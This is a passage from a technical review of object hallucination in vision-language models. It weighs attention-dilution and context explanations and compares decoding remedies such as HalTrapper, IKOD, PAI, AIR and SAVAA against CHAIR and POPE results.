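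The comparison does not rule out an effect of growing distance, because each new word in a Qwen model is still one step farther from the image than the one before. The Qwen models also differ from LLaVA-1.5 in training data, vision encoders and caption lengths, and any of these differences could hide a benefit from having fewer positions.

Chen and colleagues avoided most of these differences by training ordinary RoPE and MRoPE with the same language model and data. With 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text and no DIPE, MRoPE scored 1.6 points lower than ordinary RoPE, even though it brings the start of the image closer. They attribute the lower score to how MRoPE divides fast and slow pairs among time, height and width. But after 8,000 tokens, the few hundred positions MRoPE saves change the distance by only a few per cent, so this test could easily miss an advantage that exists in a caption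 of ordinary length.

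## Experiments that change the picture or the preceding text

Dilution and growing distance both depend on how much text the model has written, regardless of what it says, but the content could matter too. By the end of a long caption, a model has usually named the obvious objects, and it may add absent ones because it has little left to describe. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary captions because longer captions usually also cover more of the picture. Researchers have therefore changed the picture or the preceding text and recorded where, or how often, hallucinated objects appear.

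### Smaller pictures and fuller prompts

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped pictures to a central square with about a third of the original area and re-annotated the remaining objects by hand. In a second experiment, they added two sentences describing the picture to the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Both changes made hallucinated objects appear earlier in the response, by Zhou and colleagues' measure of relative position.

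Zheng and colleagues explain this by two pressures on the model, which they call completeness and coherence. A detailed description should be thorough and well formed, so the model keeps writing even when it has few recognisable objects left to describe, and it adds things that suit the scene. The description should also stay on topic without repeating itself. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a marina full of boats, began a new paragraph with "In addition to the boats", and mentioned a few people who were not there. The model runs out of objects to describe sooner with a cropped picture, which contains fewer of them, or a fuller prompt, which already mentions some.

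Dilution and distance don't easily explain the cropping result. LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into 576 image tokens, so cropping doesn't change the number of image tokens or the length of the prompt. The remaining objects also fill more of the picture, which should make them easier to recognise.

But cropping cuts through objects at the edges, and a model is more likely to misread half a bicycle than a whole one. Such errors could occur anywhere in a response, including the beginning. The sample was also only 50 images because the annotation was done by hand. If about half of the captions contained a hallucinated object, as is usual for LLaVA-1.5, the result depends on about 25 captions.

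### Whether a fuller prompt lowers attention to the image

The experiment with added sentences is harder to interpret because the extra text also competes for attention. Suppose a model usually names its first absent object in the third sentence of a caption. If the prompt already contains two descriptive sentences, the model starts its response with about as much text after the image as it would normally have after writing two sentences itself. Any harm from text length should then appear two sentences earlier. Diluted attention and a shortage of objects left to describe therefore predict the same result.

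Zheng and colleagues partly separated the effect of prompt length from that of content by comparing four-sentence prompts in which none, one or two of the sentences described the picture. They filled the rest with remarks such as "It doesn't have to be important, just whatever comes to mind." Hallucinated objects still appeared earlier as the prompt described more of the picture. If only the number of text tokens mattered, their timing should have shifted little or not at all.

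The match is not exact. Sentences differ in length, and the prompt without a description asked for the image "in detail", while the other two asked for "other details". A model that follows the request for other details has to skip the most obvious objects from the start. The comparison between one and two descriptive sentences is better because both prompts asked for other details.

Prompts of equal length can take different amounts of attention from the image. When the model is about to name an object, a sentence about a red car may attract more attention than a vague remark. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the share of attention on the image under the different prompts. If that share were the same at the first word of each response and hallucinated objects still came earlier, the content of the text would be the better explanation. If the share fell as descriptions were added, either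 the content or the drop in image attention could be the cause.

### Errors that recur

Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image and counted how many of the five responses contained each hallucinated object. On average across models, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one response.

This figure gives more weight to objects that recur, because an object that appears in four responses counts four times. If six objects appear once each and four others appear 14 times in total, the one-off objects are 6 of the 10 distinct objects but only 6 of the 20 appearances, or 30%. Still, the recurrence shows that in many errors, something about the picture makes the same false object likely regardless of the exact wording, perhaps an ambiguous region or a familiar type of scene.

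The evidence for coherence comes from where the model attends within the image. Zheng and colleagues took the attention map for each object word and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of maps from the same caption. Pairs of hallucinated objects had more similar maps than pairs of real ones. Real objects usually occupy different places, so their maps should differ, whereas the maps for hallucinated objects were diffuse. This agrees with the scattered attention that Li and colleagues found at hallucinated tokens, but it does not show that a conflict between consistency and novelty caused the scattering. A model that cannot find an object would probably produce a diffuse map whatever the reason.

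### HalTrapper

Zheng and colleagues used these patterns to build HalTrapper, which provokes hallucinations so that it can recognise and suppress them. It finds suspect objects in two ways.

HalTrapper looks for objects the model is likely to hallucinate in two ways. The first replaces the end marker of a finished caption with "There is also", which forces the model to name another object, often one that is not in the image. It then compares the attention map for that object with the maps for objects earlier in the caption and flags close matches. The second asks the model to imagine what might lie outside the frame in each of eight directions and to give a reason based on the picture. An object gains a point each time the model places it outside the frame and loses one each time it appears in a reason, since objects in the reasons are probably visible.

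The table shows how well these scores and two simpler ones separated hallucinated objects from real ones. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen hallucinated object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the provoked object's attention map | 82.3 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
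| Imagined outside the frame | 77.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Position in the response | 70.7 | 70.5 | 71.1 |
| Image attention share | 44.9 | 64.3 | 57.3 |

Position alone did better than the image attention share in all three models, and in LLaVA-1.5 the share was of no use. This counts against the idea that a model hallucinates an object because it pays little attention to the image at that word. However, the share at a single word is noisy, and averaging over many layers could hide a difference in a few of them.

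To suppress the flagged objects, HalTrapper uses contrastive decoding. It lists their names directly after the image in a reference branch, which makes the model more likely to mention them there, and subtracts that branch's scores from the normal ones:

$$\text{score} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{normal}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{with list}}$$

Here ℓ is a token's logit and α is 1. If "handbag" has a logit of 5 normally and 8 with the list, its new score is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. A word with a logit of 5 in both branches keeps its score of 5.

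With greedy decoding, HalTrapper lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 52.2% to 41.6% and its CHAIR-i from 14.6% to 11.9%. Object recall (80.3% to 80.1%) and average length (100.8 to 100.0) hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from shorter or less complete captions. Two other contrastive methods lowered CHAIR-s only to 50.0% and 51.4%, so the lists seem to matter.

The result on AMBER is less clear. HalTrapper reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucinated object from 47.9% to 36.3%, but three contrastive methods without such lists reduced it to between 37.3% and 39.5%, so most of HalTrapper's improvement may come from something the four methods share. With Qwen2-VL, HalTrapper reduced the rate from 50.3% to 46.1%, while the other three increased it.

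HalTrapper's success is good evidence that a model's likely false objects can be predicted. Zheng and colleagues also regard it as further support for their account of the errors, but a list of likely false objects would help regardless of what caused them. Lowering the score of "handbag" works equally well whether the model misread a dark patch or inferred a handbag from the presence of a woman.

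### A more descriptive opening

In the added-sentence experiment, the prompt named real objects, which left fewer for the model to mention. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), mainly a benchmark for contrastive decoding, changed the style of the preceding text without naming any more objects.

Chen and colleagues selected 120 MSCOCO images for which the first sentence of LLaVA-1.5's caption contained no hallucinated object. After that sentence, they inserted either a neutral statement that the description continued in an ordinary manner or a descriptive passage, and had the model continue. The descriptive passage called the scene "bright, colorful, clear, vivid, and richly detailed" and mentioned several colours. They cut the two continuations for each image to the same length and counted objects only in the continuations.

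| | After the neutral passage | After the descriptive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | 135 | 195 |
| Hallucinated mentions | 32 | 47 |
| CHAIR-i | 23.70% | 24.10% |
| Continuations with a hallucinated object | 24 of 120 | 38 of 120 |
| CHAIR-s | 20.00% | 31.67% |

The descriptive passage made the model name 44% more objects in the same amount of text, and hallucinated mentions rose by 47%. The simplest reading is that hallucinations rose because the model named more objects, while each mention was about as likely to be hallucinated as before. A caption with more object mentions has more chances to contain at least one error, so CHAIR-s can rise substantially even if CHAIR-i does not.

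If that is right, the preceding text affected how much the model described but not how well it used the picture. Zheng and colleagues' account could fit this result, since a passage that sets up a detailed description increases the pressure to be complete. But their account also implies that a model pushed to name more objects should run out of real ones and make more errors per mention. The error rate did not rise here, perhaps because the continuations averaged fewer than two object mentions each and the model had not run out.

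Dilution doesn't explain the difference in CHAIR-s, because the descriptive passage was slightly shorter than the neutral one. But Chen and colleagues did not report attention, and words such as "vivid" may have received more attention than the vague phrases in the neutral passage.

These counts are also small. If we treat the two sets of captions as independent, the rise in CHAIR-s is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but of uncertain size. The difference in CHAIR-i has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a moderate change in the risk per object is still possible. The neutral passage may also have discouraged the model from naming objects, because it stated that the text added no specific details or new visual information. A continuation with no inserted passage would have shown which of the two passages changed the model's behaviour.

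In a related test, Chen and colleagues used ordinary decoding to continue text generated by contrastive methods. This raised the hallucination rate from 21.26% to between 22.45% and 23.28%, depending on the method. The increase was small but occurred with all four methods.

### Replacing earlier sentences with a summary

If the length or content of earlier text encourages hallucination, shortening that text should help. Min, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried this on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*.

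In 5,000 captions, visual dependence fell sharply with position even among nouns, when measured separately for each part of speech. A changing mix of parts of speech therefore cannot fully explain the fall, although late nouns may refer to objects the model has already named.

One method summarises the earlier sentences each time the model finishes a new one. For nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and numbers, the model predicts the next token from the image and the summary. For all other words, it uses the full text to keep the caption fluent. The model can write the summaries itself, or a small separate language model can write them with less computation.

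Min and colleagues tested the method on 200 MSCOCO images with a limit of 512 tokens. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote its own summaries, CHAIR-s fell from 51.5% to 43.0% and CHAIR-i from 13.7% to 11.1%, while recall stayed at 79.1%. For InstructBLIP, CHAIR-s fell from 49.0% to 43.5% and recall from 72.7% to 72.2%. The larger LLaVA-1.5 improved by only two points, or four of the 200 captions.

A summary changes the text in several ways at once. It has fewer tokens, so it should leave more attention for the image. It may drop a false object, so that later sentences no longer build on it. It also removes phrases such as "in addition to the boats" that lead into another item. A good summary still lists the main objects, though, so a model that has run out of things to describe should still have nothing new to add. The improvement therefore suggests that a shortage of objects is not the whole explanation,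 but it doesn't show which of the changes helped.

### Merging text in the key-value cache

Yang and colleagues' method, IKOD, shortens the text in the key-value cache without requiring the model to generate extra text. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of the cache that keeps the image tokens unchanged but combines the keys and values of the text after the image, including the instruction. It runs the newest token on both the full cache and the shortened copy.

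Yang and colleagues decide what to merge based on how much attention each text token gave to the image when the model processed that token. In each layer, the 40% of text tokens that gave the image the least attention become anchors. Every other text token joins its nearest anchor, and the method averages the keys and the values within each group.

Suppose there are ten text tokens and the four with the lowest attention to the image are numbers 2, 3, 7 and 10. The groups are then 1–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9–10, and four averaged entries replace the original ten. The newest token stays separate.

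Yang and colleagues prove that merging raises the image's share of attention in a single head if the query stays the same. As before, the share is A/(A + B + T), where A is the sum of the exponentials for the image tokens. Here T is the sum for the text that the method merges, including the instruction, and B is the sum for everything else.

Because scores are dot products with the query, the score of an averaged key is the average of the original scores. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. For a group of b tokens with scores z₁ to z_b and average score z̄,

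$$e^{\bar z} \;\le\; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{m=1}^{b} e^{z_m} \;<\; \sum_{m=1}^{b} e^{z_m} \qquad \text{if } b \ge 2$$

For example, two tokens with scores of 0 and 2 contribute 1 + 7.39, or 8.39, to T. Their merged entry has a score of 1 and contributes only 2.72. A and B do not change, so the image's share must rise. If every group has at least b₀ tokens, T shrinks to at most T/b₀, and the new share is at least

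$$S' \ge \frac{A}{A+B+T/b_0}$$

In a real model, merging in one layer changes the queries in the next, so the proof does not guarantee that the share averaged over all layers will rise. In practice, it rose at 97.6% of steps in the second half of captions and at 90.4% of the steps where a hallucinated object began.

In LLaVA, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP, merging also moves the newest token closer to the image, because IKOD numbers the token according to the length of the shortened cache. In the Qwen models, the token keeps its original position. A gain in the first three families could therefore come partly from the shorter distance.

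### Combining the two predictions

The shortened cache loses detail about the wording so far, so Yang and colleagues add its scores to those of the full cache:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{merged}}$$

Suppose the full cache gives "handbag" a logit of 5.0 and "bench" 4.8, while the merged cache gives them 3.0 and 4.0. With α at 2, the merged logits are doubled and added to the full ones, giving totals of 11.0 and 12.8, so the model writes "bench". A plausibility constraint excludes words whose probability under the full cache is less than a tenth of the most probable word's. Subtracting the merged scores instead, as in contrastive decoding, raised the average CHAIR-i of the eight models from 10.1% to 15.7%.

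The table shows results on 500 MSCOCO images with greedy decoding. Each cell gives the ordinary model's value, followed by the value with IKOD.

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% to 40.2% | 15.9% to 12.5% | 77.8% to 76.1% | 84 to 89 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 33.6% to 25.8% | 8.2% to 6.4% | 65.7% to 59.7% | 214 to 327 |
| InternVL3 | 30.4% to 27.0% | 9.1% to 7.7% | 70.4% to 70.2% | 105 to 107 |
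| Qwen3-VL | 53.6% to 52.0% | 10.9% to 9.2% | 74.5% to 75.0% | 324 to 312 |
| Mean of all eight models | 36.9% to 32.4% | 10.1% to 8.0% | 68.1% to 67.1% | 153 to 171 |

Both CHAIR scores fell in all eight models, and average recall dropped by only one point. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, as its output became 50% longer but included fewer of the real objects. A variant of IKOD that increases α only when attention to the image has fallen kept that model's recall at 64.6%, but lowered CHAIR-i across the eight models only to 9.2%.

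CHAIR-i fell by about a fifth on average and CHAIR-s by about an eighth. Repetition could explain some of the difference between the two drops. If a blurred memory of the text makes a model mention the same real car twice, CHAIR-i falls even though the caption contains just as many false objects.

On POPE, IKOD raised the average F1 from 87.0 to 88.0. Yang and colleagues chose α for each model family on POPE itself, so this gain may be somewhat inflated. With sampling, the models found more of the objects that were present (84.9%, up from 80.4%), but a smaller share of their "yes" answers was right (90.0%, down from 91.9%), so they were saying "yes" more often. On these questions the merge can affect only the words of the prompt, so the improvement cannot come from reversing a decline in attention during the response.

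The method made other short answers less accurate. Average accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 68.9% to 64.8%, probably because merging the question loses details that the model needs.

### Attention or context

In a further test, Yang and colleagues compared the full and merged caches on the same picture and preceding text, at 1,694 points where a model was about to name an absent object. Merging raised the image's average share of attention from 17.8% to 24.0% and changed the most likely next word in 71.6% of cases. Combining the two predictions changed the word in 36.3% of cases and kept 87.9% of correct object words. Differences in position or in the picture cannot explain these changes, so the stored text influences whether the model names an absent object.

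The test cannot show that the extra attention to the image changed the prediction, because merging also blurs the text. If the word "woman" survives only as part of an average, it prompts the model less strongly to add a handbag, and that could also have changed the prediction.

Yang and colleagues found an average CHAIR-i of 10.3% when they merged only the instruction, no better than without merging, and 7.9% when they merged only the generated text. The benefit in captions therefore comes from merging the generated text, as both explanations would predict.

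Choosing the tokens with the lowest attention to the image as anchors raised the image's share of attention at hallucinated words by 6.2 percentage points and gave a CHAIR-i of 8.0%. Choosing those with the highest attention raised the share by only 2.4 points but still gave a CHAIR-i of 8.4%. If the benefit were proportional to the added attention, the second version would have lowered CHAIR-i by about 0.8 points, but the drop was 1.7. The second version also averaged late text in groups of about ten tokens instead of four, so it blurred recent sentences more. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from weakening the text's content, although the benefit of extra attention might also level off after the first few points.

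The results at different caption lengths also fit poorly with the fading-attention explanation. A remedy for a problem that builds up over a long caption should help more when captions are longer. But IKOD lowered average CHAIR-i from 9.8% to 7.7% with a limit of 128 tokens, the same 2.1 points as with a limit of 512. The reduction was smaller, from 6.1% to 5.3%, when a brief question produced captions of about 64 words, but that question also changed what the models described.

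The experiments show that the preceding text affects hallucination, but not how much of that effect comes from changes in attention to the image. The cropping result favours the context explanation but comes from a small sample. The summarising and merging results fit either explanation, because both methods change the text's content and reduce its share of attention.

A modified merge could separate the two effects. Adding the logarithm of the group's size to each merged entry's score would make a group of b tokens contribute b·e^z̄ instead of e^z̄. The text would then keep most of its original weight, so the image's share would rise much less, but the text's content would be just as blurred. If CHAIR still fell by as much, extra attention to the image would not be the main cause of IKOD's gains. The opposite test would leave the text intact and increase only the attention to the image.

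## Trials of amplifying attention to the image

If fading attention causes hallucinated objects, giving the image more weight at each step should reduce them. Since 2024, researchers have developed many training-free methods that do this while leaving the text intact. In LLaVA-1.5, several of these methods cut CHAIR-s by a third to a half. Results in newer models are less consistent, and the lower scores do not necessarily come from better use of the image.

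### Raising the scores of image tokens

These remedies usually act just before the softmax. In chosen layers and heads, they raise the scores of the image tokens, and the softmax then takes the extra weight from all other tokens. If every image token's exponential grows by a factor c, an image attention share of S becomes

$$S' = \frac{cS}{1 - S + cS}$$

Adding 0.69 to each score doubles the exponentials. This raises a share of 10% to 0.2/1.1, or 18.2%, rather than 20%, because the total grows too.

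A much smaller boost would undo the later part of the decline. Yang and colleagues found that the average share fell from 17.9% to 13.8%. For a single head with the same drop, a c of 1.36 would bring the share back to 17.9%.

Most published rules change each score z in proportion to its size, either by adding α|z| or by multiplying z by a factor m. The table shows how each method changes the exponential of a token's score when α is 0.2 and m is 1.2.

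| Rule | Score of 5 | Score of 0.5 | Score of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.69 | × 2.00 | × 2.00 | × 2.00 |
| Add 0.2 × \|z\| | × 2.72 | × 1.11 | × 2.72 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | × 2.72 | × 1.11 | × 0.37 |

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so two heads can have identical weights even if the scores are all near 5 in one and near 0.5 in the other. Multiplying the image scores by the same factor will affect the first head far more, which makes it hard to compare amplification strengths between heads or models. Multiplication also lowers negative scores, so it can reduce attention to the image in some heads.

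Both proportional rules widen the gaps between positive scores. For example, a 20% increase turns scores of 5 and 4 into 6 and 4.8, so the first token gets 3.3 times as much attention as the second, up from 2.7 times. The image gains attention overall, but much of the gain goes to regions that already had the most.

### OPERA and PAI

OPERA, which Huang, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early attempt to correct attention during generation, and it targets attention to the generated text rather than to the image. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (Gong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that OPERA links hallucination to attention gathering on a few generated tokens that summarise the earlier text. OPERA uses beam search and penalises candidates that rely too much on these tokens. If the pattern persists, it goes back and chooses a different continuation.

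PAI amplifies the image directly. Liu, Zheng and Chen presented it in *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024). At every step, it applies the same rule to all image tokens j:

$$\tilde z_j = z_j + \alpha |z_j|$$

PAI then runs the model without the image and subtracts part of that prediction:

$$\ell = \gamma\,\ell_{\text{with image}} - (\gamma - 1)\,\ell_{\text{without image}}$$

With γ at 1.1, PAI subtracts only a tenth of each score that the model gives without the image. PAI therefore combines amplification with a mild form of contrastive decoding, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the amplification.

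*PAINT* (Arif, Dip and colleagues, 2025) found that PAI reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 46.2% to 24.6% and its CHAIR-i from 13.8% to 6.8%. F1 fell only from 75.9 to 74.7. F1 here combines object recall with precision, the share of objects named in a caption that are in the picture.

### Choosing which image tokens to amplify

Arif and colleagues object that PAI amplifies uninformative parts of the picture along with useful ones. PAINT selects image tokens using an extra token in the vision encoder that gathers information from the whole picture. The image tokens this extra token attends to most in the encoder's first layer are called "local" tokens, and they carry details such as a bird's beak. Those it attends to most in the last layer are called "summary" tokens. PAINT takes the top quarter of each kind and adds α|z| to the scores of local tokens and β|z| to those of summary tokens.

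Their best setting lowered CHAIR-s to 17.6% and CHAIR-i to 4.0%, but F1 fell to 71.8. The results for different values of α show how abruptly the captions change:

| α | CHAIR-s | F1 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.4% | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.7 | 18.0% | 72.0 | 179.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.6% | 51.1 | 41.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 8.7 | 10.0 |

Amplification had no useful effect with α up to 0.5, and at 0.9 the model hardly described the image. At 0.7, the captions were nearly twice as long as usual but had a lower F1. The model may have repeated itself or written about things outside MSCOCO's 80 object categories. Several rows in the results for β are identical to rows for α, so they cannot show what β contributes.

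It is also unclear whether choosing the right tokens matters. With the strengths fixed, CHAIR-s fell steadily as PAINT amplified more tokens, from 44.0% when it amplified a tenth of the tokens to 12.8% when it amplified three tenths. Amplifying an equal number of random tokens would show whether PAINT's selection is better than chance.

Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Attention to details, logits to truth*, instead choose which image tokens to boost by their similarity to the text, to favour the parts of the picture relevant to the task. They also change beam search to prefer continuations with more attention to the image.

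*See What You Are Told* instead moves attention within the image, from sinks to other image tokens. In *TokenPenalty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that this helps with short answers but harms captions, citing a rise in CHAIR-s from 51.0% to 52.4% in LLaVA-1.5. Their other figures do not support such a negative reading. The captions named more of the objects in the image (recall rose from 75.2% to 79.1%) with hardly any change in length, and each mention was slightly less likely to be false (CHAIR-i fell from 15.2% to 14.5%).

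### Calibration by position and confidence

Fazli and colleagues combine two corrections. The first addresses the habit of attending to certain image positions whatever the picture shows. They record each head's attention to a meaningless image, then use the inverse of those weights to flatten the head's attention to the real picture. A setting β determines how much of the flattened version to use:

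$$V_s = (1-\beta)V + \beta V_u$$

V contains the original weights on the image tokens, and V_u contains the flattened ones. Fazli and colleagues intend the flattening to preserve the image's total attention, but their printed formula does not. For example, if two tokens have weights of 0.15 and 0.05 on the meaningless image, applying the formula to those same weights gives each token 0.0075, so the total falls from 0.20 to 0.015. Unless a later step rescales the weights, this correction would reduce attention to the image.

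The second correction amplifies the image only when the model is unsure. If the most probable next token has a probability p below a threshold, the method multiplies the image scores by

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\min}\,p + \lambda_{\max}(1-p)$$

For example, if λ_min is 1 and λ_max is 1.5, a probability of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.3. This scaling is based on their finding that hallucinated objects tend to have low probabilities, but it does not address confident errors.

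Fazli and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They report hallucination rates that were on average 4% lower than the best competing method's on CHAIR and 1.8% lower on AMBER.

### Rebalancing selected heads

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened in only 20 attention heads per model. They chose these heads by removing one head at a time and measuring how much the probability of hallucinated tokens fell. In LLaVA-1.5, the 20 heads with the largest effect gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 heads with the least effect.

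Removing the heads changed the predictions, so this is better evidence than a correlation between attention and errors. It shows that these heads contribute to hallucination, but not that they do so because they attend little to the image. A head that supplies the language prior would naturally attend mostly to text.

When one of the selected heads attends too much to text, the method, called AIR, multiplies its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. At a text-to-image ratio of 5.1, this would raise the image's share of the combined weight from about 16% to about 87%. That increase is far larger than the share the image loses during a caption. AIR also evens out the attention weights, so that single tokens dominate less.

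In LLaVA-1.5, with a limit of 256 tokens, AIR reduced CHAIR-s from 51.8% to 28.8% and CHAIR-i from 13.7% to 8.6%. The reallocation alone lowered CHAIR-s to 32.1%, while the evening out alone lowered it to 48.6%, so most of the reduction came from shifting attention between text and image. The score on MM-Vet, a general test of open-ended questions, rose from 27.6 to 32.0, which suggests the intervention did not damage the model's other abilities. Sun and colleagues did not compare AIR with PAI, and all four of their models date from 2023.

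### Too weak at some steps and too strong at others

*SAVAA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a fixed amplification factor affects individual words. LLaVA-NeXT described 200 AMBER images, first normally and then with the image scores multiplied by 1.2. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini marked the hallucinated words in both versions. Amplification removed many of them but left others and introduced new ones. Raising the factor to 1.6 removed most of those that had remained, and reducing attention to the text removed most of the rest.

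They conclude that no single amplification factor suits every step. This is plausible, but changing an early word alters everything after it, so even a random disturbance would remove some errors and create others. They also instructed GPT-5-mini to count doubtful cases as new errors, which could inflate the count of new errors. A word can also disappear under stronger amplification because the model no longer mentions the object.

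SAVAA sets the factor anew at every step, using a risk score for the previous token:

$$\text{VGE} = \alpha \bar H + (1-\alpha)(1-G), \qquad r = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{VGE}}{\gamma},\, 1\right), \qquad m_t = 1 + (m_{\max}-1)\,r_{t-1}$$

H̄ is the uncertainty of the model's prediction, scaled from 0 to 1. G is the highest probability that any image token gives to the predicted word under the logit lens. The score can therefore flag a confident error, such as a "camera" that LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated with almost no uncertainty. SAVAA also divides the scores of the prompt's text tokens by a fixed number.

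For LLaVA-NeXT, α and γ are 0.5 and the maximum factor is 1.1. If H̄ is 0.1 and G is 0.2, VGE is 0.45, the risk r is 0.9 and the next factor is 1.09. With these settings, any word that the image tokens do not decode to gets a risk near 1, probably including words such as "of". The factor may therefore stay close to its maximum for much of the caption. The one-step delay is another weakness, since the risk at "a" determines the amplification at "handbag".

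The trial on newer models is more informative than the rule itself. The table shows CHAIR-s on 500 MSCOCO images.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 33.8% | 58.8% | 41.4% |
| PAI | 39.6% | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| SAVAA with text suppression only | 31.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% |
| SAVAA | 28.8% | 46.0% | 34.4% |

PAI worsened CHAIR-s in two of the three models. On AMBER, it increased, in all three models, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object, although the descriptions also covered slightly more of the real objects.

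PAI may have been at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues ran it with default settings but tuned SAVAA for each model on 500 other MSCOCO images. They also did not test a fixed factor in the same layers with the same text suppression, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of changing the factor at each step.

Raising SAVAA's maximum factor to 2.0 affected the three models very differently, which shows that a factor that is safe in one model can badly degrade another's captions. In Qwen3-VL, CHAIR-s fell to 7.4%, but F1 also dropped from 75.3 to 55.9. In InternVL3.5, CHAIR-s stayed at 35.2%, with an F1 of 74.6.

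At the recommended setting, SAVAA reduced the number of tokens in Qwen3-VL's captions that GPT-5-mini judged to be hallucinated from 9,439 to 8,180. Shorter captions do not explain the drop, since the total number of tokens rose slightly, from 167,284 to 168,503. False objects fell by 19%, but false attributes, such as a wrong colour, fell by only 3%. More attention to the image seems to improve which objects the model names more than how it describes them.

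### Objects and relations

Gong and colleagues found a similar limit with relations between objects. A model may recognise a man, a cake and candles but wrongly state that the man is blowing the candles out. They applied PAI's amplification to LLaVA-1.5 at increasing strengths and tested it on POPE and on Reefknot, a benchmark of questions about relations. F1 on POPE rose steadily, by a total of 3.11 points. The Reefknot score improved with mild amplification but returned to about its starting level with stronger amplification.

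The rise on POPE may partly reflect more "yes" answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PAI raised LLaVA-NeXT's recall on POPE's adversarial questions from 93.8% to 95.1% but lowered its precision from 74.5% to 71.0%, and F1 fell. In Ren and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 often overlooked objects that were present, so the same shift towards "yes" could raise its F1.

To explain the results on relations, Gong and colleagues compared where the model attended within the image over time in 500 correct and 500 hallucinated descriptions of relations. Attention moved between regions more in the correct descriptions, while in the hallucinated ones it tended to stay where it had been, a pattern they call visual inertia.

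They then created inertia artificially by adding each step's previous attention pattern to the current one. At full strength, this lowered the Reefknot score from 64.4 to 47.7. Mixing two patterns also changes how concentrated attention is, so they ran a control that matched the concentration using only the current step, and it scored 55.9. About half of the drop therefore came from the change in concentration, and the rest seems to come from carrying old attention forward.

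PAI made attention more persistent in 1,000 MSCOCO captions. This may be because its rule widens the gaps between positive scores, which favours regions that already receive the most attention. If so, uniform amplification could help a model detect a man in the picture but make it slower to shift its attention to his mouth.

The same paper proposes IVE, which increases the contribution of image tokens to which attention has just risen sharply and slightly reduces the contribution of those that have long dominated attention. On Reefknot's yes/no questions, IVE raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 64.4 to 67.2, compared with 64.7 for PAI and 65.1 for OPERA. This modest gain suggests that when and where the model attends to the image matters, as well as how much.

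### OPERA, VCD and PAI in one setup

Results from a single setup are more useful because baselines differ so much between trials. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same MSCOCO images with the same prompt. VCD is a form of contrastive decoding that uses a distorted image, and VAR is an earlier method that rescales attention.

Their own method, SAE, uses a separate model to divide the picture into regions such as "sofa" and "dog". It measures how widely each head's attention spreads over these regions, then boosts the image scores more in heads with scattered attention. The results for LLaVA-1.5 were:

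| Method | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Object recall | CHAIR-s with a 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.9% | 13.6% | 78.1% | 21.3% |
| Beam search | 52.1% | 14.1% | 78.5% | 18.7% |
| OPERA | 48.5% | 13.7% | 78.1% | 17.0% |
| VCD | 55.4% | 15.7% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| PAI | 30.1% | 8.8% | 70.8% | 19.2% |
| VAR | 25.3% | 6.5% | 69.2% | 16.6% |
| SAE | 24.2% | 5.9% | 68.2% | 16.4% |

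The first three columns are for a limit of 512 tokens. At that limit, OPERA did slightly worse than greedy decoding but better than ordinary beam search, on which it builds. OPERA can therefore look useful or useless in a paper that compares it with only one of these methods. Sun and colleagues, for instance, report a drop from 51.8% with greedy decoding to 44.1% with OPERA.

The three methods that amplify or rescale attention had by far the lowest CHAIR scores, but they also reduced object recall. PAI also lowered CHAIR-s in two newer models, from 31.6% to 26.2% in Qwen2-VL and from 33.8% to 27.6% in InternVL2. This conflicts with its poor results in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5. Differences in the models and in PAI's settings could both contribute to the discrepancy.

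Song and colleagues were comparing their own method, SAE, with others. SAE's result in the main comparison is identical to one from their tests of SAE at different strengths, so they seem to have chosen the strength with those scores in view. SAE's lead over VAR is also only 1.1 points. PAI's large advantage over OPERA and VCD is more credible, because Song and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour PAI.

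### Why a lower score does not settle the cause

The best support for the fading-attention explanation in these trials is that amplifying attention to the image reduced hallucination more in longer captions, as the explanation predicts. PAI lowered CHAIR-s by only 2.1 points with a limit of 64 tokens, but by 16.9 points, from 46.9% to 30.0%, with a limit of 128. AIR shows the same pattern, with a drop of 6 points at 64 tokens and 23 at 256. By contrast, merging text in the cache and changing the position encoding gave no clear extra benefit in longer captions.

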